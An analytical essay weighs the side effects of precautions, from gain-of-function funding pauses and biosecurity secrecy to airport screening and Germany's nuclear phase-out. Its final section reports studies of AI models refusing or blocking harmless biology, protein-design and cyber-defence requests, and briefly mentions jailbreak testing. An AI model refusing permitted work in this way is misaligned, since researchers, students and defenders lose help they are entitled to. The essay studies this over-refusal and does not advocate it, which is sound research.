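The select agent rules control who may hold a pathogen. A separate dispute began in 2011 over what scientists may do with one. Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

In 2014 several accidents at federal laboratories alarmed the government. Workers at the Centers for Disease Control may have been exposed to live anthrax, and forgotten vials of smallpox turned up in a storeroom. That October the Obama administration paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. The pause affected 21 projects. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, later exempted ten of them, including work on MERS. The first Trump administration lifted the pause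 in December 2017 and introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals. The 11 projects without an exemption faced a long delay of three years, but nobody has shown whether this delayed any medicine.

The second pause was much broader. On 5 May 2025, the day before a stricter review system was due to take effect, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" until they had a new policy. The order covered any infectious agent or toxin and seven kinds of result, such as making it resistant to drugs or changing which species it infects. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) told scientists that the agency would accept no requests for exceptions. CIDRAP's *New executive order targets certain pathogen research; states sue HHS over restructuring* quotes Andrew Pekosz, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, warning that a strict reading would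 stop people studying drug resistance in seasonal flu, which develops it anyway.

By July 2025 NIH had suspended about 40 projects. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis, HIV and hepatitis C, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. Officials had flagged 12 of these because the work might make the bacterium resistant to treatment or harder to detect. Most of the suspended studies used common methods to find genes that already let tuberculosis survive antibiotics or hide from the immune system. The group also cites a *Washington Post* report that NIH's deputy director had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the agency's own reviewers considered safe. He sent the White House a list of another 172 awards that might be suspended.

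The group has an interest in the money, but its count looks sound. A *Science* news story from August 2026 also reports that about half of the 40 suspended projects were on tuberculosis, and that others did not directly involve a pathogen but studied the antibodies people make against deadly viruses.

### The policy of July 2026

The United States Government (2026) released the permanent policy in July. It forbids federal funding for the seven kinds of research if they could also have "significant negative societal consequences". It also bans rebuilding extinct pathogens, such as the 1918 flu virus, and creating "mirror" organisms, whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that earlier policies relied on a limited list of pathogens, while this one starts from the possible consequences.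 Purely computational work is mostly exempt.

Research that might fall under the ban goes to a single new review body, which should normally give its advice within 90 days. Scientists must first submit a plan showing how they will change the experiment to avoid a forbidden result. Anyone who fails to recognise and report such a result can lose existing grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

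Under these incentives, a scientist who reports too little may lose her funding, but no one is penalised for abandoning a harmless experiment. This could discourage research well beyond the banned work. Even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, said the policy could be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should invest in safer facilities and training rather than prohibit research.

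None of the 40 projects had resumed when the policy appeared, and NIH has since suspended at least a few more. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps all flagged work paused until the review body exists and the agency has issued its own guidance. The review body was due in October and the guidance in November, although another passage of the policy allows 180 days for the guidance, or until January 2027. By early December, no project was known to have resumed. Any project that then has to wait for a full review will have been idle for more than a year and a half.

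The tuberculosis studies might still be released, because a treatable disease that spreads slowly is unlikely to overwhelm hospitals. But the 2025 order also covered only research that could have significant consequences for society, and that limit did not protect the studies.

Restrictions have spread to other work. In October 2026 NIH revived a network that studies emerging diseases but banned it from looking for new viruses in wild animals. According to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026), researchers said the ban conflicts with the network's purpose.

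### One escape against many lost experiments

Supporters of these bans argue that a single escaped pathogen could do more harm than losing all the research the bans prevent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, wrote that some categories of research are too risky to pursue. SARS escaped from a Beijing laboratory in 2004 and infected several people before officials contained it. The flu strain that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to one from about 1950, which suggests that it came from a frozen sample, released through either a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial.

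In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that a year's work on a deadly, contagious flu virus in one laboratory had a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. At the lower chance, if a pandemic killed 20 million people, each year of work would kill 2,000 people on average. The experiments would have to save more lives than that to be worthwhile, and Lipsitch and Inglesby thought safer methods could provide most of the same knowledge.

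Fouchier replied that his laboratory had extra safeguards and put the chance of an outbreak at less than one in 33 billion years, which would make the expected deaths close to zero. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than three million. Lipsitch and Inglesby relied on past infections in other high-security laboratories, which may not represent Fouchier's. Fouchier multiplied together the risk reductions from many separate precautions. This is valid only if the precautions seldom fail together, and a careless or exhausted worker may defeat several at once. His estimate is much harder to believe, but the real risk could still be well below Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate.

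The argument for a ban is strongest for experiments like these, which give a deadly virus the ability to spread easily among people. It barely applies to tuberculosis, which already infects people everywhere and kills about 1.3 million a year. An escaped drug-resistant strain would be serious for those who caught it, but doctors already find several hundred thousand resistant cases a year.

Delay could easily do more harm. Suppose a new vaccine would cut tuberculosis deaths by a tenth, and the suspended studies had a 1% chance of bringing it forward by one year. Stopping them would then lead to 1,300 more deaths on average. The 1% is invented, and the true figure might be far smaller, since most basic research leads to no treatment. Nobody has estimated it, and the government has not published an estimate of how many lives suspending these particular studies might save.

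### When secrecy harms the defenders

Governments can also restrict what scientists tell each other. Secrecy may keep a recipe from an attacker, but it can leave defenders uninformed and mistakes uncorrected.

In 2013, American scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin, the most poisonous substance known, that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence because no treatment was known. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) notes that withholding the sequence also limited how many groups could work on a treatment. Because of the secrecy, the mistake went uncorrected until other laboratories received the bacteria and found that the toxin was less novel than it had seemed and that an existing antitoxin worked.

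An American advisory board recommended that journals leave out details from two papers on H5N1 experiments, but Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in September 2011. Other scientists replied that people monitoring bird flu needed to know which mutations to look for. The virus had killed 454 of the 860 people with confirmed infections by the time Lewis and colleagues wrote, although mild cases often go uncounted. The board changed its mind in March 2012, and both papers appeared in full within a few months. Meanwhile, newspaper readers could learn from the dispute which experiment experts considered most dangerous. There is no evidence that the delay caused a death or that publication helped an attacker.

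Secrecy can also make people repeat dangerous work. In 1997 Russian scientists reported that they had made an anthrax strain that could defeat their country's vaccine. American officials asked for a sample to see whether it would defeat the American vaccine too. Russia did not send one, so the Pentagon planned to make the strain itself.

*The New York Times* revealed this plan in September 2001, along with two other secret American projects. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb that contained no live pathogen, and the Pentagon had built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial parts and used it to grow harmless bacteria. Officials said all three projects were defensive. But government lawyers disagreed about whether the bomb was legal under the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, and the United States had not mentioned the projects in its yearly declarations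 under that treaty. A foreign government could hardly have distinguished the projects from weapons work, so they are another example of the security dilemma.

No rival is known to have started a weapons programme because of these projects. The better example comes from Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet programme before he defected. He said that he and his colleagues had assumed the United States was still secretly making germ weapons, though it had stopped in 1969. His account depends on memory, and Soviet leaders had other reasons to continue, but it suggests that even mistaken suspicion can be dangerous.

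### When openness backfires

In 2006 a committee of the American National Academies concluded that restricting the flow of information was unlikely to stop people misusing biology and would probably "weaken national and human security", according to FAS's *National Academy Views Biosecurity, Access to Information*.

Lewis and colleagues agree that secrecy can do this, but give examples of openness backfiring too. When Western powers publicly renounced germ warfare in the 1920s, Japan concluded that such weapons must be useful and developed them. American officials prompted al-Qaeda to begin a bioweapons programme by worrying publicly about bioterrorism. In 2001 Australian scientists who wanted to control mouse numbers published a way to make mousepox kill vaccinated mice. The same change might help smallpox overcome the vaccine. Defenders of publication replied that it warned other scientists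 against making such a virus by accident and encouraged the development of smallpox drugs.

Lewis and colleagues think the decision to publish should depend on who might misuse the information. A few skilled attackers, such as a hostile state's scientists, could probably discover it for themselves, so publishing mainly helps the defenders. If there are many unskilled attackers, withholding even an easy discovery may stop most of them. The decision should also depend on the possible damage. They think the botulinum sequence could at worst have helped to make a weapon of terror, so sharing it was probably right, at least with selected laboratories. A vaccine-resistant smallpox virus could threaten civilisation, so publication should require a stronger justification.

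This argument is more useful than the Academies' warning, which was a prediction about restrictions in general and did not test any particular one. It also fits the cases better. The botulinum scientists could have shared the sequence with a few trusted laboratories from the start, and the H5N1 dispute would have done less harm if someone had settled what to publish before the experiments began. Gigi Gronvall, one of the people behind the argument, is also among the sharpest critics of the 2026 policy, which shows that someone can accept that some information is dangerous without supporting a broad ban on research.

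### More laboratories, more insiders

The anthrax letters killed five people and led the United States to spend far more on biodefence. If the spores came from a biodefence laboratory, the extra spending may have increased the danger it was meant to reduce.

The Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher at the Army's institute at Fort Detrick, had sent the letters alone. Ivins had died of an overdose in 2008, before any trial. The scientific part of the case rested on several unusual mutant variants among the spores in the letters. Investigators looked for the same variants in samples from laboratories around the world and traced the matches to a flask in Ivins's care, labelled RMR-1029.

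At the FBI's request, the National Research Council independently reviewed this work. Its *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it. Some of the mutations might have arisen separately in another culture, a possibility investigators had not examined rigorously. The letters could not have been filled straight from the flask. Someone must have grown more bacteria first, which might have taken two or three days or several months, and the reviewers could not say how much skill it required. They did not assess the rest of the evidence against Ivins or give an opinion on his guilt.

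The uncertainty about Ivins matters less for policy than it might seem. All the letters contained the Ames strain, which scientists had isolated from a dead cow in Texas in 1981 and shared among laboratories. A laboratory stock was therefore very probably the original source, whoever sent the letters. But the sender wasn't necessarily an insider, because an outsider might have stolen the bacteria or obtained them from an insider.

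The number of places where this could happen then grew. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 415 registered laboratories at the second-highest safety level in 2004 and 1,362 in 2008. Morse reports that more than 13,000 people had approval to handle select agents by the end of 2012. Background checks would not have caught someone like Ivins, who had no criminal record and had worked at Fort Detrick for decades. The government later added ongoing checks on staff who work with the 13 most dangerous agents.

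If the controls halved each person's chance of misusing a pathogen, but the number of people with access tripled, the total risk would still rise by half. No one knows whether access tripled, because laboratories that only held select agents did not have to register before the 2002 law. The count of laboratories starts in 2004, and one institution can have many laboratories.

Accidents are easier to count than deliberate misuse. Laboratories reported 639 possible releases of select agents between 2004 and 2010. Eleven workers were infected, but none died or infected anyone else. In 2015 the Army discovered that one of its laboratories in Utah had been sending out live anthrax for a decade, thinking it was dead. Nearly 200 laboratories had received it, either directly or from other laboratories, but nobody fell ill.

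The expansion also funded useful medicine, including much of the work on an Ebola vaccine that has protected people in several outbreaks since 2015. The increase in insiders therefore does not make the whole programme a mistake. But the medical benefit came from particular projects, and a laboratory that contributes little to them still adds people with access to stored pathogens.

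## Harms predicted in advance and reviews of many cases

A forecast published before a decision is a fairer test of whether officials could have foreseen the harm than hindsight, which makes many of these harms look obvious. Researchers can compare the forecast with what they later measured. Officials cannot be blamed for ignoring a forecast published after the decision, even if it is just as accurate.

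### A warning about airport queues

In July 1996 TWA flight 800 crashed off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. Many people suspected a bomb, although the FBI later all but ruled out a crime. Airports added security checks within days, and passengers had to arrive half an hour earlier. A commission under Vice President Al Gore then proposed twenty more measures, including machines to find explosives in luggage.

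In *The Cost of Antiterrorist Rhetoric* (1996), the economist Hahn warned that the delays would lead some travellers to drive instead of fly. He expected about 60 more deaths a year, with a range of 30 to 140. His warning came after President Clinton had signed most of the commission's proposals into law, but almost five years before Congress ordered airports to screen every checked bag.

In *The Economics of Airline Safety and Security*, a longer version of the article, Hahn valued a passenger's time at $42 to $48 an hour and used earlier research on how travellers respond to the cost of flying. His figures imply that a half-hour delay would cut air travel by about 3%. American roads had 17 deaths per billion vehicle-miles, but people who give up a flight mostly drive on rural interstates, where the rate was 11.7. Airline passengers are also safer drivers than average because of their age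 and sex, which brought the rate down to 8.9.

Blalock and colleagues later found that baggage screening reduced passenger numbers by about 6%, twice the fall Hahn expected from a half-hour delay. Hahn had put a higher price on waiting than they did, but had assumed that travellers would respond much less to it. His figure for road deaths per mile driven was probably more accurate than theirs. They thought airlines would lose 8.6 million boardings in a quarter. At about 600 miles each, Hahn's rate gives about 46 road deaths instead of their 129, even if everyone drove alone. That is still three times the 15 a quarter he predicted, but the fall in passengers seems to have faded within months, so his yearly figure may not be far off.

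Hahn did not foresee how many people would avoid flying out of fear. This had little to do with queues and probably led to many more deaths. His estimate of the benefit also now looks too low. Sabotage of American airliners had killed about 21 people a year since 1982, so he concluded that the measures would cause more deaths than they prevented even if they ended airline terrorism completely. Including the attacks of 2001 raises the average for 1982 to 2001 to about 165 a year, well above 60. Hahn had said that he could not rule out a dramatic increase in terrorism. The side effect was much easier to estimate than the risk of a rare attack because he had data on millions of ordinary journeys.

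In 1995 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) studied a proposal to make parents buy a separate airline seat for each infant and strap the child into a safety seat. It estimated that the rule would save five infants over ten years but cause 30 to 100 more road deaths, because some families would drive instead. The Gore commission recommended the rule anyway. The FAA declined to adopt it in 2005, partly because of the predicted road deaths, so nobody can check the forecast against an outcome.

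### What the German models predicted

Germany's parliament voted for the nuclear phase-out on 30 June 2011. Traber and Kemfert's *German Nuclear Phase-out Policy* (2012) and Knopf, Pahle and colleagues' *Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2014) modelled its effects. Both papers came out too late to serve as warnings before the vote, but both teams had released earlier forecasts.

Claudia Kemfert and Thure Traber published their first forecast in DIW Berlin's *The Moratorium on Nuclear Energy* (2011). The English version is dated 1 July, a day after the vote, but the German original was out by the end of May. The Ethics Commission for Safe Energy Supply, which advised Chancellor Merkel, cited it in *Germany's energy transition* (2011), dated 30 May. On 10 June in Berlin, Brigitte Knopf's team presented slides titled *Einstieg in den Ausstieg* (Knopf, Pahle and colleagues, 2011), with projections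 of electricity prices, carbon emissions and the need for fossil-fuel plants.

Kemfert and Traber simulated the electricity market for 2011, assuming that the reactors shut in March would stay closed. The table compares their results with the 2019 estimates by Jarvis and colleagues.

| | Forecast for 2011 | Later estimate for 2011 to 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear output lost per year | 48 terawatt-hours | About 53 terawatt-hours |
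| Share replaced by hard coal | 45% | Just over half |
| Share replaced by gas | 17% | About a sixth |
| Wholesale electricity price | 6% higher | About 4% higher |
| Deaths from air pollution | No forecast | About 1,100 a year |

This forecast is impressive on electricity. It also predicted that the power sector's carbon dioxide emissions would rise by about 26 million tonnes, or 9%. Kunz and Weigt, in *Germany's Nuclear Phase Out*, compared several models with what happened from 2011 to 2013 and found that modellers had been right to expect small effects on prices and a slight increase in fossil generation. They concluded that the phase-out had gone smoothly. But a slight increase in fossil generation can still kill many people, and a before-and-after comparison leaves out the coal that Germany would have stopped burning if the reactors had stayed open.

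The longer-range forecasts were less accurate. Knopf and colleagues had assumed that a permit to emit a tonne of carbon dioxide would cost 26 euros in 2015, but by May 2013 the price had fallen to about 3 euros. Cheap permits favour coal over gas, because coal plants need more of them. Renewable power also grew faster than the models assumed, which reduced the need for fossil fuels. The Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply had expected renewables and energy saving to fill most of the gap, with help from fossil fuels, "especially gas".

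### The missing calculation

Jarvis and colleagues point out that earlier studies of the phase-out covered prices, investment and carbon emissions but left out local air pollution, which accounts for over 70% of the cost they measured. The omission is hard to excuse, because a rough estimate was already possible in the spring of 2011. Kemfert and Traber expected hard coal and lignite plants to produce an extra 23.4 terawatt-hours a year, and four years earlier Markandya and Wilkinson had estimated that European coal power caused 24.5 deaths per terawatt-hour. Multiplying the two figures gives about 570 deaths a year, close to the lower of Jarvis and colleagues' two later estimates, 540 and 1,100.

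Markandya and Wilkinson estimated that gas causes about 2.8 deaths per terawatt-hour, so using gas instead would have reduced the toll to about 65 deaths a year. Officials could therefore have seen that the closures would probably kill people and that the number of deaths would depend heavily on the replacement fuel.

One reason for the omission seems to be that the debate treated fossil fuels as a climate problem. Umweltbundesamt (2011), Germany's environment agency, argued that the country could give up nuclear power from 2017 without harming climate protection or building more new coal plants than those already planned. The European Union limits total carbon emissions from power plants, so in principle any increase in Germany forces cuts elsewhere. But the limit does not apply to soot, and people living near a German coal plant breathe its smoke even if other countries cut their emissions.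 Those cuts might save lives abroad, though the low price of emissions permits suggests that there was little pressure to make them.

The Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply wanted reactors to run only until a "less risky" supply could replace them, and it judged that the supply replacing the eight reactors already offline met that test. The test should have led it to consider deaths from smoke, but its chapter on fossil-fuel plants discusses carbon dioxide, efficiency and gas supplies and leaves those deaths out.

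An estimate of 570 deaths might not have changed the recommendation. Some commissioners rejected nuclear power categorically, because they thought the damage from a major accident had no calculable limit and so could not be weighed against other harms. Others were willing to compare risks, but the commission agreed that a rational person need not multiply damage by probability. This view is defensible, but anyone who gives extra weight to disasters still needs to know how many ordinary deaths they are accepting in return.

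### Why forecasts of cost run high

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared cost forecasts with later assessments for 25 rules, mostly American ones on pollution and safety at work. The forecast of total cost was too high for 12 rules and too low for 6, although businesses often complain that regulators underestimate the cost of new rules.

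Many of the cost forecasts were too high only because the rules achieved less than regulators expected, so those overestimates don't show that the rules were better value than expected. Suppose officials expect a rule to remove 100,000 tonnes of pollution at $1,000 a tonne, for a total of $100 million. If some factories ignore the rule and others had already cleaned up, it may remove only 60,000 tonnes. The cost falls to $60 million, but the benefit falls by the same proportion.

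For ordinary pollution and workplace rules, Harrington and colleagues found that forecasts of the cost per unit were too low about as often as too high. The forecasts were consistently too high for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, which let firms find the cheapest way to comply. Harrington and colleagues name unexpected innovation as an important reason for the overestimates. Agencies may also base their estimates on the most expensive case, or relax a rule after making the forecast.

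Later work has weakened the claim of a general bias. In 2005 the White House budget office reviewed 47 rules and concluded that agencies overestimated benefits more often than costs. In 2006 Harrington reviewed a larger set and found that agencies tended to overestimate both benefits and costs, with no clear bias in the ratio between them. A statistical test in 2011 could not rule out that cost forecasts were right on average, though individual forecasts were often badly wrong. Careful follow-up studies are scarce, so the evidence probably doesn't support a stronger conclusion.

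This research compares only direct costs, such as the price of a filter, and leaves out side effects. An agency can therefore overestimate what a rule will cost industry and still miss deaths that the rule will cause. The companies that pay for the filters supply much of the agency's information, and they have a reason to exaggerate. They are also much more likely to object to an estimate that is too low than to one that is too high. A family that will drive instead of flying because of a rule has no lobbyist and does not know that the rule affects it. German forecasters studied household bills closely and expected them to rise by at most 1.4%, but nobody in the process was responsible for counting deaths from smoke.

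### Four false alarms out of 88

Critics, on the other hand, may exaggerate the harm from precautions. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined this in a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, building on work they had published with Martin Krayer von Krauss in 2007. They searched the literature and asked experts, and collected 88 cases in which governments had supposedly regulated a danger that did not exist.

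Only four cases held up under review. One was the American swine flu vaccination programme of 1976. Another concerned saccharin, which caused bladder cancer in rats through a process that was later found not to apply to people. The other two were limits on irradiated food, which proved safe to eat, and the American response to a corn fungus in 1971. The fungus had destroyed about 15% of the previous year's crop, so farmers planted more corn, but the fungus did little damage in 1971 and prices fell. Only the swine flu programme is known to have killed people.

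The other 84 cases did not qualify. In some the danger was real, in others scientists had not yet settled the question, and in others the government had never regulated the supposed danger. Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is a poor reason to avoid precaution, and that governments have far more often ignored real dangers.

The review is good evidence against the claim that regulators constantly chase imaginary risks. But it is weak evidence that precautions seldom do harm, because it also excluded cases in which a measure reduced one risk and increased another. Reactor accidents do happen, so under these criteria Germany's nuclear phase-out could not count as a false alarm, however many people died from coal smoke. Neither could the evacuation of Fukushima's nursing homes.

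The 88 cases were accusations, many of them from opponents of regulation, and nobody knows how many precautions they came from, so four out of 88 is also not the rate at which precautions prove unnecessary. Graham and Wiener's collection of countervailing risks was selective too. The two camps argued about such trade-offs in the *Journal of Risk Research* in 2008, but neither had a random sample of precautions. Experts had good reason to think a swine flu pandemic possible, so that case does not show that officials were wrong to prepare.

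### Predictable harms and surprises

Harm from substitution has been the easiest kind to predict. People were already driving and power companies were already burning coal before the decision, so analysts knew roughly how deadly each was. They only had to guess how many people or power plants would switch, and in these two cases they were right to within a factor of about two. The obstacle to preventing the harm was that officials did not ask for the calculation or did not use it.

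Forecasters have done worse when the harm depended on something they had not yet observed. Health officials had detailed surveys of reactions to the smallpox vaccine, but they had missed heart inflammation. Hahn could work out how travellers would respond to a queue but not to an attack. Energy modellers knew how each type of power plant worked, but misjudged the permit price that helped decide which ones would run.

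Some predicted harms also never happened. In 2011 many Germans feared that closing the first reactors would cause power cuts. DIW Berlin correctly forecast that the existing plants could meet demand, and warned only against closing all the reactors at once. People tend to remember a warning like Hahn's because it partly came true, while few record the predicted side effects that never appeared. Two or three good forecasts therefore show that some harms can be predicted, but they don't show that the next warning will be right.

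## Observed costs of AI safeguards and rules

AI safeguards have a much shorter record than reactors or vaccines, and most of the costs measured so far are small, such as a model refusing to answer a question. The figures usually cover weeks or months, and many come from the companies that make the models or from people whose work the safeguards interrupt. Few include an estimate of what would have happened without the safeguard, and none includes the number of attacks it prevented.

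### Refusing harmless questions

*Over-refusal* occurs when an AI model refuses a harmless request because a safeguard misclassifies it as dangerous. Testers measure it by writing harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a frozen computer program, and counting how many the model refuses.

In AI companies' own tests, models appear to refuse very few harmless requests. The *Claude 4.1 System Card*, a safety report from the American AI company Anthropic, gives a refusal rate of 0.08% for Opus 4.1, or about 1 harmless request in 1,250. Opus 4.5 refused 0.23%, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*. Anthropic reported that Opus 5, released in 2026, had one of the lowest rates of any recent model.

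Other tests give a much wider range. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an older collection, and 15% to 45% of those in FalseReject, a newer one. The FalseReject prompts were designed to provoke mistaken refusals, so the rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary users are refused.

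The result also depends on which part of the system a tester examines. Many companies run a *classifier*, a smaller AI program that checks each request and can block it before the model answers. On one set of difficult harmless prompts, the classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Testing the model alone would have missed about three quarters of the refusals. Similarly, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5, a more powerful model it released in 2026, very rarely refused harmless requests in the areas Anthropic's usage policy covers. But at launch, the model's classifiers blocked almost every question about biology.

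### Biologists

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the block was deliberate. The company's tests suggested that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone making a biological weapon, and its classifier could not yet reliably distinguish requests for such help from legitimate ones. When the classifier flagged a request, a less capable model answered instead.

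For *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous tester called seconds0 gave 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic set to Fable 5. The classifier blocked 43, including all 15 on high-school biology, one of which was about natural selection in giraffes. It blocked 11 of the 15 on virology and none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. An earlier model, Opus 4.8, answered all 120. Fifteen questions per subject is a small sample, but 15 blocks out of 15 leave little doubt that the classifier overblocks high-school biology. In the programming tool that seconds0 used, a blocked question returned an error message instead of an answer from the weaker model.

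In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier, which reduced the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85%. If users asked much the same questions before and after, the company later decided it could answer roughly six in seven of the requests it had blocked. Fable 5 still does not help with virology, toxicology or molecular design, so professional biologists gained much less from the change than students and doctors did.

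An average can hide a large cost to one group of users. At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. If 1 session in 50 concerned biology and the classifier blocked all of those and no others, the average would be only 2%, but biologists could not use the model for biology.

The best comparison across companies is *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), which gave 19 models the same protein-design tasks and changed only the protein. The benign version used an ordinary human protein, and the "dual-use" version used one that was a toxin or came from a dangerous organism. A separate set of 15 prompts openly asked for help with something harmful, so a good safeguard should refuse all of them. The table gives refusal rates for six of the models.

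| Model and maker | Benign tasks | Dual-use tasks | Openly harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 92% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 58% | 88% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 3% | 82% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 0% | 1% | 1% |

Grok's results suggest that a model can recognise openly harmful requests without refusing most ordinary research. DeepSeek's model did not obstruct researchers, but it would not have stopped an attacker either. Refusals of benign tasks more than doubled from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, although Opus 4.6 already refused every harmful request. On this test, the tighter safeguard hindered researchers considerably with no benefit. It may have made the model harder to trick, which a test using plain prompts cannot measure.

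The dual-use column is harder to interpret. One task was to design a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which is how many antitoxins work, so refusing it may also hinder legitimate work. The researchers work for a company in this field and have an interest in fewer refusals. But they published most of their prompts, and the differences between models are far too large to come from slanted wording.

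A refusal matters more when a program chains many steps together, because one refusal can stop the whole job. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier test in which three of six leading models refused every protein-design task. Researchers can often switch to a more permissive model, but so can attackers, so switching reduces both the harm a refusal does to research and the protection it provides. Both effects are greatest when the model that refuses is much better than the others. No study has yet shown that a refusal delayed a treatment or stopped a weapon.

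Anthropic says that without the broad block it would have held Fable 5 back for weeks or months. Biologists would then have used the weaker model anyway, and everyone else would have had to wait too. The narrower classifier of August, which makes the first one look needlessly broad, did not exist at launch. This defence of the block depends on the company's own account of what it would otherwise have done.

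Hidden safeguards can block fewer harmless requests than visible ones. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's apology for safeguards that users could not see. The company had hidden them because attackers find it harder to work around a safeguard they do not know about, so a hidden safeguard can be narrower. Making them visible meant blocking more harmless requests for a time.

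OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers, and it offers vetted institutions a less restricted service. Anthropic reports in *Expanding support for scientists* that it has begun a similar program with the US government and enrolled the first participants.

### Defenders against hackers

Security teams have to discuss attacks to stop them, so a safeguard meant to block attackers may also block them. For *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues collected 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams defend computer networks against professional hackers. Three AI models refused 12.2% of the requests. They refused 30.5% of those containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

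The models refused students more often when they said they had permission. They refused 21.8% of these requests, but 13.7% when the researchers deleted the claims of permission. Attackers often make the same claim, so the models may have learned to distrust it.

The true refusal rates are probably lower. A program counted refusals by searching for set phrases, and in a sample of 200 answers it found refusals in 50%, while human readers found them in 35%. One of the phrases was "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about malware might contain. That could explain part of the high 34.3% rate for malware analysis. The models also date from 2024. The researchers planned to compare refusals with the teams' scores but report no result, so it is unclear whether the refusals helped the hackers win.

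More recently, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in its programming tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refused more harmless ones. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wide safety margin, knowing it would block some harmless uses, because the model had become better at hacking. The company had found no critically severe "jailbreak", meaning a way to trick the model past its safeguards. Testers inside and outside the company had earlier found Fable 5's hacking safeguards extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. That is real evidence of protection, but it doesn't show how many people tried to misuse the models.

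### Removing knowledge from an open model

A classifier protects a model only while its developer runs the model on its own computers. Developers of *open-weight* models publish the model files, so anyone can run and modify the model, and nobody can recall it. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, therefore tried to leave dangerous knowledge out. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company removed hacking material from the texts and exercises it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept material on general programming.

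Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts, so this is one of the few AI safeguards whose effect can be measured by direct comparison. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks on the company's test of exploiting software flaws, and the released version solved 81%. The failure rate therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%.

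The removal worked, but it probably gave little protection. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% of the tasks, so general improvements in training added far more hacking ability than the removal took away. DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker could use that instead.

These scores do not measure how much the cuts harmed legitimate users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, just behind the 66.4% of Anthropic's Opus 5.5. That rules out a severe loss of programming ability, but the uncut version might have scored higher. Defenders probably lost something, because they look for flaws in their own software much as attackers do. Moonshot itself argues that open models help organisations check old software that gets little attention. Testing both versions on finding and repairing flaws would show how much of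 that help the cuts removed.

### The cost of complying with AI laws

There are forecasts of what AI laws will cost, but hardly any measurements. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies estimated that a company that didn't already meet any of the requirements would pay about €29,000 extra for a system that cost €170,000 to develop, or 17%. The Commission's own estimate was only €6,000 to €7,000 for such a system, plus a few thousand euros to check that it complied.

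The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, published a far higher forecast that year. It expected the Act to cost €31 billion over five years and to reduce investment in AI by almost a fifth. CEPS replied that the forecast applied the cost of high-risk systems much too widely. If high-risk systems made up a tenth of spending on AI and each cost the full 17% more, total spending would rise by 1.7%.

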